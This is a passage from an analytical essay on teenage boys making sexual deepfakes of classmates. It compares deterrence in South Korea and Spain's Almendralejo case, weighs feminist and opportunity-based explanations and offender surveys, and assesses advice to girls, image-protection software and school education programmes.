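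Even after all this effort, a boy who makes a sexual deepfake probably has a low chance of arrest. South Korea has about 2.6 million secondary pupils. If 1% of them had made a fake nude of a real person, the low end of the American and Czech estimates, there would be 26,000 makers. Police arrested 895 teenagers for deepfake offences in a year, which would be one for every 29 makers. The true rate is higher if many of the 26,000 made their picture in earlier years, and lower if many of those arrested had only shared or watched.

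### What pupils thought the cause was

In December 2024 South Korea's education ministry published a survey of 2,145 middle and high school pupils. The Asia Business Daily's *Teenagers Who Answered "Deepfake Is a Crime" Cited 'Joke' as the Cause* reports that 89% called sexual deepfakes at school a crime that deserves punishment, and that pupils most often cited pranks as the cause. 백 and 박 add that 85.5% thought education would help prevent them and 79.8% chose quick and certain punishment. None of the five answers they list is about heavier penalties, so the survey doesn't show whether pupils would have rated those higher.

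These pupils were explaining what other people do. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told the August 2026 forum that many young suspects treat the pictures as entertainment to share with friends and say they didn't know the offence was serious. Suspects have an obvious reason to tell the police that, but it matches what the pupils said. If both accounts are right, young people still excuse the pictures as a joke in a country where nearly everyone knows they are illegal. Raising the maximum sentence from five years to seven does nothing to counter that excuse. An arrest at a nearby school might, because it shows pupils that the police take the pictures seriously.

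The education ministry said that schools punished deepfake cases severely, but only 21 of 181 punishments in Gyeonggi and 8 of 89 in Seoul were heavy, according to *Gov't claims aside, students receive slaps on wrist for deepfake porn*. Jeon Su-min, a lawyer, explained that school committees regard the offence as violence without face-to-face contact, and see no need to move a boy to another class if the girl is already in a different one. According to the fifth prediction, the mildness of these punishments matters less than how quickly and reliably schools act.

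Schools and courts have also imposed heavy punishments. The Korea Daily's *Deepfake Crime* (2026) describes a high school student who was expelled and now faces prosecutors over images of a teacher and classmates. 서울신문's *딥페이크로 교사 성착취물 제작한 10대 법정 구속* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a court in Incheon sent a teenager to prison for images he had made in middle school of five teachers and six other people, including schoolgirls. Two months earlier, the same newspaper's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026) described eight boys at one middle school who had made and shared fakes of ten victims. Four were 14 or older, and police sent their cases to prosecutors. The other four, perhaps only months younger, went to the juvenile court.

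### Almendralejo

Almendralejo is a town of about 30,000 people in Extremadura, in south-western Spain. In 2023, boys there made fake nudes of girls from the girls' social media photographs and shared them on WhatsApp. When the school year began that September, girls learned from classmates that the pictures existed and told their mothers.

One of the mothers, Miriam Al Adib, was a gynaecologist with a large following on Instagram. She posted a video about what had happened to her daughter, and other families came forward. The mothers formed a group and went to the police, who identified at least 11 local boys within days. More than 20 girls were victims, the youngest aged 11. Most of the suspects were between 12 and 14, according to news reports.

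Spanish juvenile courts deal with people aged 14 to 17. Children under 14 have no criminal liability, and prosecutors pass their cases to child protection services, which can require a course or other support. Prosecutors did this with the youngest boys at Almendralejo. In June 2024 the juvenile court in Badajoz convicted 15 others of 20 counts of creating child sexual abuse images and 20 counts of offences against the girls' moral integrity. It gave each a year's probation and ordered classes on sex education, gender equality and the responsible use of technology.

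The Spanish court ruled under existing laws about nine months after the first complaints. The boys' case in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, took 28 months from the first report and also ended in probation. As a deterrent, the Spanish outcome was light but fairly quick, and it was certain for the boys the police had identified.

The data protection agency took longer to act. In November 2025 it fined one person €2,000 for spreading an image from the case, and reduced the fine to €1,200 because the person admitted responsibility and paid early. Data protection law applied because a recognisable face is personal data, even on someone else's body. Such a fine doesn't depend on whether the image counts as pornography, but one imposed two years later can hardly have affected anyone's decision to forward a picture.

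The case also changed the political debate. In March 2025 the government approved a bill on protecting minors in digital environments and sent it to parliament. The bill proposed an offence of spreading sexual deepfakes without consent, punishable by one to two years in prison. It would also have raised the age at which children can consent to the use of their data from 14 to 16 and required manufacturers to build parental controls into devices. The new offence mainly concerned adult victims, since the Badajoz court had already shown that existing law covered children.

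Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, use Almendralejo as an example in their study of 1,331 reported incidents involving children and AI. They class it as malicious use and argue that the decisive control was over what the image tool would produce. They also say that controls on users can't prevent such a case, because the girls never used the app. But the boys did, and an age check might have stopped some of them. Either measure would have acted before the pictures existed, whereas a court can prevent such pictures only by influencing what other boys do later.

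### Two countries as a test

The two approaches differ in almost every respect that matters for the prediction, except the age limit.

| | South Korea | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Age of criminal responsibility | 14 | 14 |
| Younger children | Juvenile court from age 10 | Child protection services |
| Law | New offences and higher maximums in 2024 | Existing offences, in Almendralejo |
| How cases come to light | Complaints, a national crackdown, undercover officers, data from platforms | Mainly complaints |
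| Known outcomes for pupils | From school sanctions to prison | Probation and classes, in Almendralejo |
| Evidence on trends | Police counts, rising from 2023 to 2025 | No comparable series |

If heavy penalties with active detection worked much better than probation and classes, pupils in South Korea should make fewer of these images than pupils in Spain, or the number should fall faster there. Nobody can check either prediction. Spain has no regular count of peer-made deepfakes, and the survey in which one in five young people reported AI nudes of themselves covers only one point in time. Korean police counts rose partly because police looked harder for the offence, so the rise doesn't reliably show that pupils made more of the images.

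Even with better data, South Korea and Spain would be hard to compare because too much differs between them. The Korean scandal was national and centred on Telegram, with chat rooms organised around schools and universities, while the Spanish one began in a single town and spread through WhatsApp. South Korea also increased the severity and certainty of punishment within the same few weeks, and Telegram began to cooperate at about the same time, so even a clear fall in Korean offending could not be attributed to the longer sentences. Governments also tend to pass such laws just after a crisis, when reported cases are unusually high and likely to fall whatever parliament does.

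A comparison within South Korea would be more useful. Children become liable to criminal punishment on their fourteenth birthday, and nothing else important changes that day, since most pupils stay in the same middle school. Police could use suspects' dates of birth to work out how old each was when he made the image. If the fear of prison deters, boys who have just turned 14 should offend less than boys a few months younger. Lee and McCrary's result from Florida suggests that the difference would be small. The test could mislead if police record younger children less carefully, or if few boys know about the age limit. Korean media discuss the limit often, though, because politicians have repeatedly proposed lowering it to 13.

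To test whether a greater chance of being caught deters pupils, police could introduce a measure such as rapid requests for companies' records in some provinces a year before the others. If the law is the same everywhere, a difference between provinces in how many pupils admit in an anonymous survey to making images would have to come from detection or publicity about it. Nobody appears to have tried this, and police are unlikely to delay a measure for a year in some provinces during a national scandal.

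### Whether children should face criminal law

The first argument against treating these boys as criminals is that there are so many of them. On the estimate above, enforcing the law against every maker would bring some 26,000 Korean pupils before the courts, most of whom would probably never have done it again. The trials that Petrosino and colleagues combined suggest that formal processing would make some of them slightly more likely to offend, perhaps because a record closes off jobs and courses or because they meet more serious offenders. The minimum sentences in the Korean law on child exploitation were also written with adult exploiters in mind. A five-year minimum is grossly disproportionate for a 15-year-old with one picture, so police and prosecutors have to look for ways to avoid applying it, and the outcome depends on which official has the case.

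Heavy penalties can also make punishment less certain if they make pupils and head teachers more reluctant to report. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child asks states to set the age of criminal responsibility at 14 or higher and to deal with children outside the courts where possible. Speakers at the Korean forum, who included a police officer, also thought punishment had reached its limits with suspects this young and called for more education. But pupils already know that the pictures are wrong, so 백 and 박 conclude that lessons should address them as bystanders who can help a victim instead of warning them as future offenders.

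Yet decriminalisation would have drawbacks that the deterrence studies don't measure, the most practical being the loss of evidence. Without an offence, the police usually can't get a warrant for a phone or demand a company's records, and in the American cases those records identified the second boy. Certainty of discovery, which the research supports as a deterrent, therefore depends partly on the existence of a crime, though not on a long sentence.

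Some of the young offenders are also not curious beginners. Moon describes a 15-year-old who had made 590 fake videos of celebrities and ran three Telegram channels with more than 800 users. In another case, four teenagers, led by a 17-year-old, forced girls into making real videos by falsely telling them that fake ones of them were already circulating. A talk from a counsellor is not an adequate response to either case, and the girls would be right to see it as a sign that the state did not take them seriously. The women who marched in Seoul made the same complaint about how the courts treated adults. Justice for the victims is a reason to punish even if punishment deters nobody.

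These arguments concern different stages of a case, so they conflict less than they seem to. Combining quick reporting with a modest consequence, the compromise that suits schools, can work in the courts too. The usual result for a first offender under 18 could be a short period of supervision, an apology if the girl wants one, help with getting copies removed and no lasting record. Prosecutors can reserve detention for boys who persist, extort or sell the images. The Badajoz court came fairly close to this, although it treated all 15 boys the same and gave its judgment nine months after the complaints. A system built on the research would put less effort into the length of the sentence and more into shortening that delay.

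## Motives, gender and the burden on girls

Whether harsh or lenient, a court acts only after a boy has wanted a fake nude of a girl he knows. Many feminist scholars think this wish is the real problem, and that closing a nudification tool only changes the form the abuse takes. Their case is strong because it explains why boys make most of these images and most victims are girls, which an account based on opportunity explains poorly.

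### The same phones, different behaviour

In the Czech survey, boys were 3.56 times more likely than girls to have made a sexual deepfake. Something other than access must explain most of that difference, because boys and girls in the same class have much the same phones, app stores and pictures of one another.

Feminist scholars explain boys' sexual deepfakes of girls in terms of male power. They argue that boys grow up in a culture that treats girls' bodies as something for boys to judge and share, and that a fake nude is a new way of doing so. Social learning theorists put more weight on imitation and reward, arguing that boys do what their friends applaud. The Canadian criminologist Walter DeKeseredy combined these ideas in 1988 in his theory of male peer support, which holds that men who abuse women often have male friends who advise them, approve of the abuse and make it seem normal.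 If any of these accounts is right, a boy who loses access to a deepfake app could instead spread a rumour about the girl or pass round a real picture.

Respect Victoria, an Australian state agency, began its report *‘Your image belongs to you’* after boys at Victorian schools made fakes of their classmates. The report adds that social media feeds teach boys contempt for girls. It cites experiments in which researchers set up accounts posing as young male users, and the platforms showed these accounts misogynistic videos whether or not they had looked for any, sometimes within two minutes. If such material has spread during the same years as the deepfake tools, worsening attitudes may explain some of the rise in deepfakes, alongside easier access. The report also cites a British survey in which children who had seen misogynistic content were five times more likely to think it acceptable to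 hurt someone physically. This is only a correlation, since children who already think so may seek out such content.

*Explaining peer-generated AI-CSAM*, published in *Criminology & Criminal Justice* in July 2026, treats the images as both youth offending and gendered harm. It starts from the claim that AI has transformed sexual harm, particularly towards women and girls, by making synthetic sexual images quick to create. Speed and gender both belong in that explanation, and the dispute is over which one prevention should address.

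Defenders of the opportunity account can reply that the ratio between boys and girls doesn't show how many of either an obstacle would stop. If an obstacle halved the number of makers of each sex, boys would still be 3.56 times more likely than girls to make an image.

Defenders of situational crime prevention can also point out that opportunity is less equal between boys and girls than it looks. According to Respect Victoria, developers train nudification apps overwhelmingly on images of women and girls, and the apps often don't work on pictures of boys. A girl who wanted revenge on a boy would therefore have a worse tool, and less to gain from using it. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) argues that a fake hurts a woman more than a man because people already shame women for being sexual, so the picture damages her reputation in a way that has no equivalent for him. In Felson and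 Clarke's terms, sexism raises the value of the target. This reply works, but its explanation of that value comes from feminist theory.

Critics who say that abuse merely changes form are predicting displacement from one offence to another. The usual substitute for a fake nude is a real one, and most 13-year-olds don't have a real nude of the girl they want to embarrass. A rumour is easier to start but less convincing than a picture. Researchers could test for displacement by asking girls about every kind of sexual harassment at school before and after a popular tool disappeared. If fakes became rarer but the total amount of harassment stayed the same, the critics would be right.

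### What makers say about their reasons

The largest study of young people's motives comes from Spain. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido (2026) surveyed an online panel of 1,210 people aged 16 to 29 in June and July 2024 for *AI altered explicit imagery abuse*. Of these, 143 (11.8%) said they had made fake intimate or sexual content of people close to them, such as friends, relatives or classmates, and 152 (12.6%) said they had shared such content.

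They then used logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with an act when the other characteristics are held constant. The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't. An odds ratio of 2 means that one group's odds are twice the other's.

| Comparison | Making | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
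| Men with women | 1.53 | 1.66 |
| Aged 20–24 with 16–19 | 2.70 | No clear difference |
| Aged 25–29 with 16–19 | 2.63 | No clear difference |
| Post-compulsory schooling with compulsory only | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Higher education with compulsory only | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Other sexual orientations with heterosexual | 1.76 | 3.28 |
| Political right with left | No clear difference | 1.79 |

Men were more likely than women to make these images, but the gap was small (14% against 10%). G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido had expected the youngest group to make the most, but it made the fewest (6%, or about 21 people). The characteristics in the model explained very little about who had made an image (0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1), and a standard test suggested that the model fitted the data badly.

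The survey is a weak test of the feminist account, although its results seem to count against it. The question about making images didn't mention consent, yet the paper treats every yes as non-consensual. The overall rate is also several times higher than in the Thorn and Czech surveys, which suggests that some people answered carelessly. Careless answers shrink the relative gap between the sexes. If 8% of men and 8% of women had wrongly ticked "yes", the true figures would be roughly 6% and 2%, a ratio close to the Czech one. The survey is also a weak test of the opportunity account, because it didn't ask how respondents found a tool or how easy it was to use.

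G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido have only indirect evidence on motives. They asked about the motives of everyone who admitted any of several kinds of digital sexual abuse, whether or not that person had made a fake. The answers fell into two patterns. One combined wanting attention, trolling and flirting, and the other was mainly not having thought about the consequences. They also asked why people in general make such content with AI, which makers could answer without describing themselves. They conclude that making fakes is more often playful or experimental, while sharing them has more to do with money or the wish to hurt. This conclusion is plausible but rests partly on respondents' opinions about other people.

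Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, of whom 3.2% (about 230 people) had made, shared or threatened to share an AI fake. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports the reasons they gave. Those who made images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or to show off, while those who shared them most often called it fun or a joke. But 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they had wanted to destroy the person's reputation, and 12% of makers and 20% of sharers said they had done it for money.

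Opportunity theory best explains the motive of curiosity about a new tool, because that curiosity depends on the tool being available. The ten perpetrators whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed in June 2024 often mentioned curiosity, and several were surprised at how easy the pictures were to make. One called it "quite a simple task" and found that scary. Flynn and colleagues conclude that commercial tools, together with acceptance of these images and a lack of punishment, have drawn in people who might not otherwise have made them.

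The same interviews also support the critics. Seven of the ten people interviewed had also misused real intimate images, which suggests a general willingness to abuse that didn't depend on AI. All ten had shared the fakes they made, so curiosity alone doesn't explain what they did. One man said his friends treated real pictures of women as trophies but admired his fakes for the skill involved. The interviews can't show what these eight men and two women would have done without the tools. They were also adults, aged 22 to 53. Curiosity about AI was most common among those over 35, who had grown up without it, so a 14-year-old may find the technology much less remarkable.

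### Men who report being targets

Nearly all the victims in school cases are girls, but in adult surveys men report more victimisation than women. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports on a study that Nicola Henry led at RMIT University in Melbourne. The study's size and countries match those of the survey of 7,231 adults, so it probably uses the same data. In the study, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share an AI-made intimate image of them. Among people who had shared such images, 56% reported sharing images of men and 41% reported sharing images of women.

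One explanation is that men make sexual deepfakes of one another as a joke. Two of the men Flynn and colleagues interviewed had made pictures of male friends in sexual situations with other men, one for stag parties and the other because the group had been teasing the friend for "acting a bit gay". Another explanation is blackmail by strangers. One man in the Australian interviews had refused to pay a person who had turned pictures from his social media account into sexual fakes.

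Feminist scholars can explain the jokes fairly easily, because the humour depends on treating gay men as inferior and the audience is again other men. They can also point out that women in the RMIT study reported more fear for their safety and more damage to their health than men did. But the figures count against the claim that these images are always something men do to women. The figures are weak evidence about schools, because the survey asked only about events after the age of 18.

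### Dares, teasing and rejection

Situational crime prevention deals with dares and group pressure through its techniques for reducing provocation. Cornish and Clarke's examples include controls on violent pornography, slogans telling people it's fine to say no, and splitting up troublemakers at school.

A dare usually lasts a few minutes, while the group is together and someone is holding a phone, so a delay that outlasts the group's patience could defeat it. For example, a general image service could make new accounts wait a day before editing photographs of people. Nobody has tried this against sexual deepfakes, and it wouldn't stop a boy who already had an account. A school can also act on the group by keeping phones away at lunch, or by moving the boy who issues the dares to another class for a while.

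Friends' reactions matter as much as the dare. The man whose friends admired his fakes recalled that no one had told him not to send them. In another case, a couple of members of an online group objected when it began editing pictures of a woman, but up to 20 people still took part. One objection may therefore not be enough, and schools probably need several pupils who are willing to speak up.

Rejection is a separate kind of provocation. Flynn and colleagues found the wish to cause harm only where a relationship had ended or someone had turned down an advance. One man sent fakes of a former partner to workplace chat groups and later said his own "evil thoughts" had surprised him. He resembles Cornish and Clarke's provoked offender. A delay might have helped in his case too, although anger after a break-up can last for months. A parent or teacher who knows about a bad break-up is better placed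 than any app to notice the risk.

These techniques answer part of the objection, because they help explain why a boy makes a picture on a particular day and treat his friends as part of the situation. They don't explain why the dare is to undress a girl rather than do something else forbidden. Cornish and Clarke take the content of a provocation as given, whereas feminist scholars want to change it. The two approaches overlap on peer pressure, because countering it means changing what a group of boys rewards, which is also what a programme on gender norms tries to do. The main difference is that a phone rule works only while staff enforce it, whereas a change in norms is meant to last after the pupils leave.

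### Advice to girls

Routine activity theory takes the likely offender as given, so it leads almost automatically to advice for potential victims. A girl can make her account private, remove followers she doesn't know or post fewer pictures. This target hardening takes little effort, doesn't require a company's cooperation and can start the same day.

A private account also gives a girl little protection against classmates, who are usually among the followers she has accepted and can get pictures elsewhere. The Lancaster boys used yearbooks and video chats as well as social media, and the North Carolina images reportedly came from a softball photograph. A girl can't control who sees her yearbook photo, and a classmate can photograph her in the corridor.

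Even when the advice works for one girl, it may not reduce the number of victims. A boy fixated on one girl may give up if he can't get her picture, but a boy who wants a fake of anyone in his year will choose a girl whose account is still open. Making every under-18's account private by default avoids some of this, because it covers everyone without requiring the girls to do anything.

Privacy settings make more sense against strangers than against classmates. In four of the Australian victim interviews, people described extortionists they had met online, who needed a victim's pictures and list of friends to make their threats work. Parents' advice to keep accounts private is sensible against this extortion, but sexual deepfakes made by their daughter's classmates are a different crime.

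Advising girls to make their accounts private or stay off social media harms them in ways that a count of offences doesn't measure. Girls who withdraw lose some of their friendships and public life, while the boys they are avoiding face no such loss. The advice also invites people to blame a girl who is targeted for having kept her account public. Bloxsom and colleagues reviewed research on children coerced into making sexual images of themselves and found no consistent approach to ensuring that the children were not held responsible. If even coerced children may be blamed, a girl whose holiday picture was used to make a deepfake may be blamed too.

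Advising girls to post less can also give boys an excuse. One man whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed defended editing a woman's pictures by saying, "if you don't want something out there, you don't put it out there". When a school gives girls this advice in an assembly, the boys in the room hear nearly the same argument. By Clarke's own standards this is a bad measure, because it makes the offence easier to justify while making the target only slightly harder to reach.

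Controls on tools avoid burdening girls because the tool, an example of what Clarke called a facilitator, is in the offender's hands. Jiao and colleagues suggest a related control, requiring image services to verify that the person in a photograph has consented before altering the picture. This would put the burden on the user and the company. The check would inconvenience people editing family photographs, so a service would probably have to limit it to changes that expose the body.

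### Photographs that resist editing

Some researchers have tried to protect the photograph itself with software that adds noise too faint for people to see. The noise should disrupt an image model so that its edits fail. A girl could treat her pictures this way before posting them and keep her account public.

Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) tested four such methods in *BODYBENCH*, which seems to be the first test against nudification. To avoid making fake nudes of real people, they generated pictures of 648 clothed adults who don't exist. They scored each method from 0 to 1, where 1 means the altered picture showed no nudity or exposed skin.

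| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| No protection | 0.15 to 0.49 |
| Best method, ideal conditions | 0.95 |
| Same method, conditions closer to real use | 0.28 to 0.74 |

The only real success was the result of 0.95, which required the defender to know in advance exactly how the other person would edit the picture. No girl can know that about a boy in her class. The other methods did poorly even under ideal conditions.

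Earlier tests made the methods look better because they used harmless edits, such as putting a person against a new background. They also judged success largely by how much the pixels changed. Qiwei and colleagues found that this measure was almost unrelated to whether the result showed nudity (a correlation of −0.16). A girl who relied on the earlier results would have thought her pictures were safer than they were.

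The test, like earlier research, used a single image model, and newer commercial tools could be easier or harder to resist. Protection may improve, but even a perfect method would cover only treated photographs, not those already online or taken by other people. It would also remain a chore for girls unless platforms applied it automatically to every upload by a user under 18.

### What lessons and campaigns have measured

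Most critics of the opportunity account prefer education because it addresses the motive. It also reaches pupils whatever tool they use. But most evaluations measure what people know or intend, and very few measure what they do.

The Internet Watch Foundation ran a British campaign called Think Before You Share for six weeks in the summer of 2024. Its videos, podcast advertisements and school materials were mainly about real nude pictures that teenagers take and pass on. The campaign received 122 million social media impressions. In February and March 2025 the evaluators surveyed 1,347 people, including 573 teenagers, nearly all from a market research panel. Only 28.9% of respondents had seen the campaign when it ran, so the evaluators showed everyone the materials before asking for their views.

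Of the 449 teenagers who answered the question, 91% agreed that because of the campaign they would think before sharing images of other people. This shows they understood the message, and perhaps that they knew which answer the researchers hoped for. The survey had no comparison group and didn't ask whether anyone had shared or made an image. Even if it had asked, other surveys suggest that only 1% to 3%, or about four to 13 of the 449, would have made a fake nude, which is far too few to show a change.

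The campaign did measure use of Report Remove, the British removal service for young people. Visits rose by nearly 37% compared with the previous two months, and the number of users aged 13 to 15 who opened the first step of a report rose by 90%. Most of the rise seems to have come through the campaign's website. The increase benefits victims, but it doesn't show that fewer pupils passed on a picture.

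Research on other sexual violence has the same weakness. In 2014 Sarah DeGue and colleagues at the CDC, the American public health agency, reviewed 140 evaluations of programmes meant to stop people committing it. Only three approaches had reduced sexually violent behaviour in a rigorous study. One was the situational programme of building measures in the New York middle schools. Another was Safe Dates, a ten-session course for pupils aged about 13 to 15 in North Carolina. Four years later, its pupils reported less physical and sexual dating violence than a control group. The brief, one-off sessions that schools most often provide had no lasting effect on behaviour.

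Coaching Boys Into Men is the programme that best fits the evidence on friends. Sports coaches at American high schools give their male athletes short weekly talks about respecting girls and speaking up. In a trial by Elizabeth Miller and colleagues, athletes at schools that used the programme reported a year later that they abused girlfriends less, and laughed along with friends' abuse less, than athletes elsewhere. Their attitudes and intentions to step in were no different by then. Behaviour can therefore improve without a lasting change in the answers about attitudes and intentions that most campaigns rely on. A campaign that changes those answers may presumably also leave behaviour as it was. The coach is close to Felson's intimate handler, and a boy's regard for him may matter more than the content of the talks.

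None of these trials covered deepfakes, and nobody has counted how many pupils the measures aimed at tools have stopped. The case for education is stronger where it addresses the boys who might make, forward or applaud a picture. Respect Victoria recommends teaching "image autonomy", the idea that people should decide whether others may photograph them, alter the picture or pass it on. The term was coined in 2018 by the head of Body Safety Australia, an organisation that works with children, parents and teachers. Such lessons place responsibility on everyone with a phone rather than telling girls to stay out of view. Respect Victoria relied on existing literature and focus groups with a small number of Body Safety Australia's educators, so the effect of these lessons on pupils' behaviour is still unknown.
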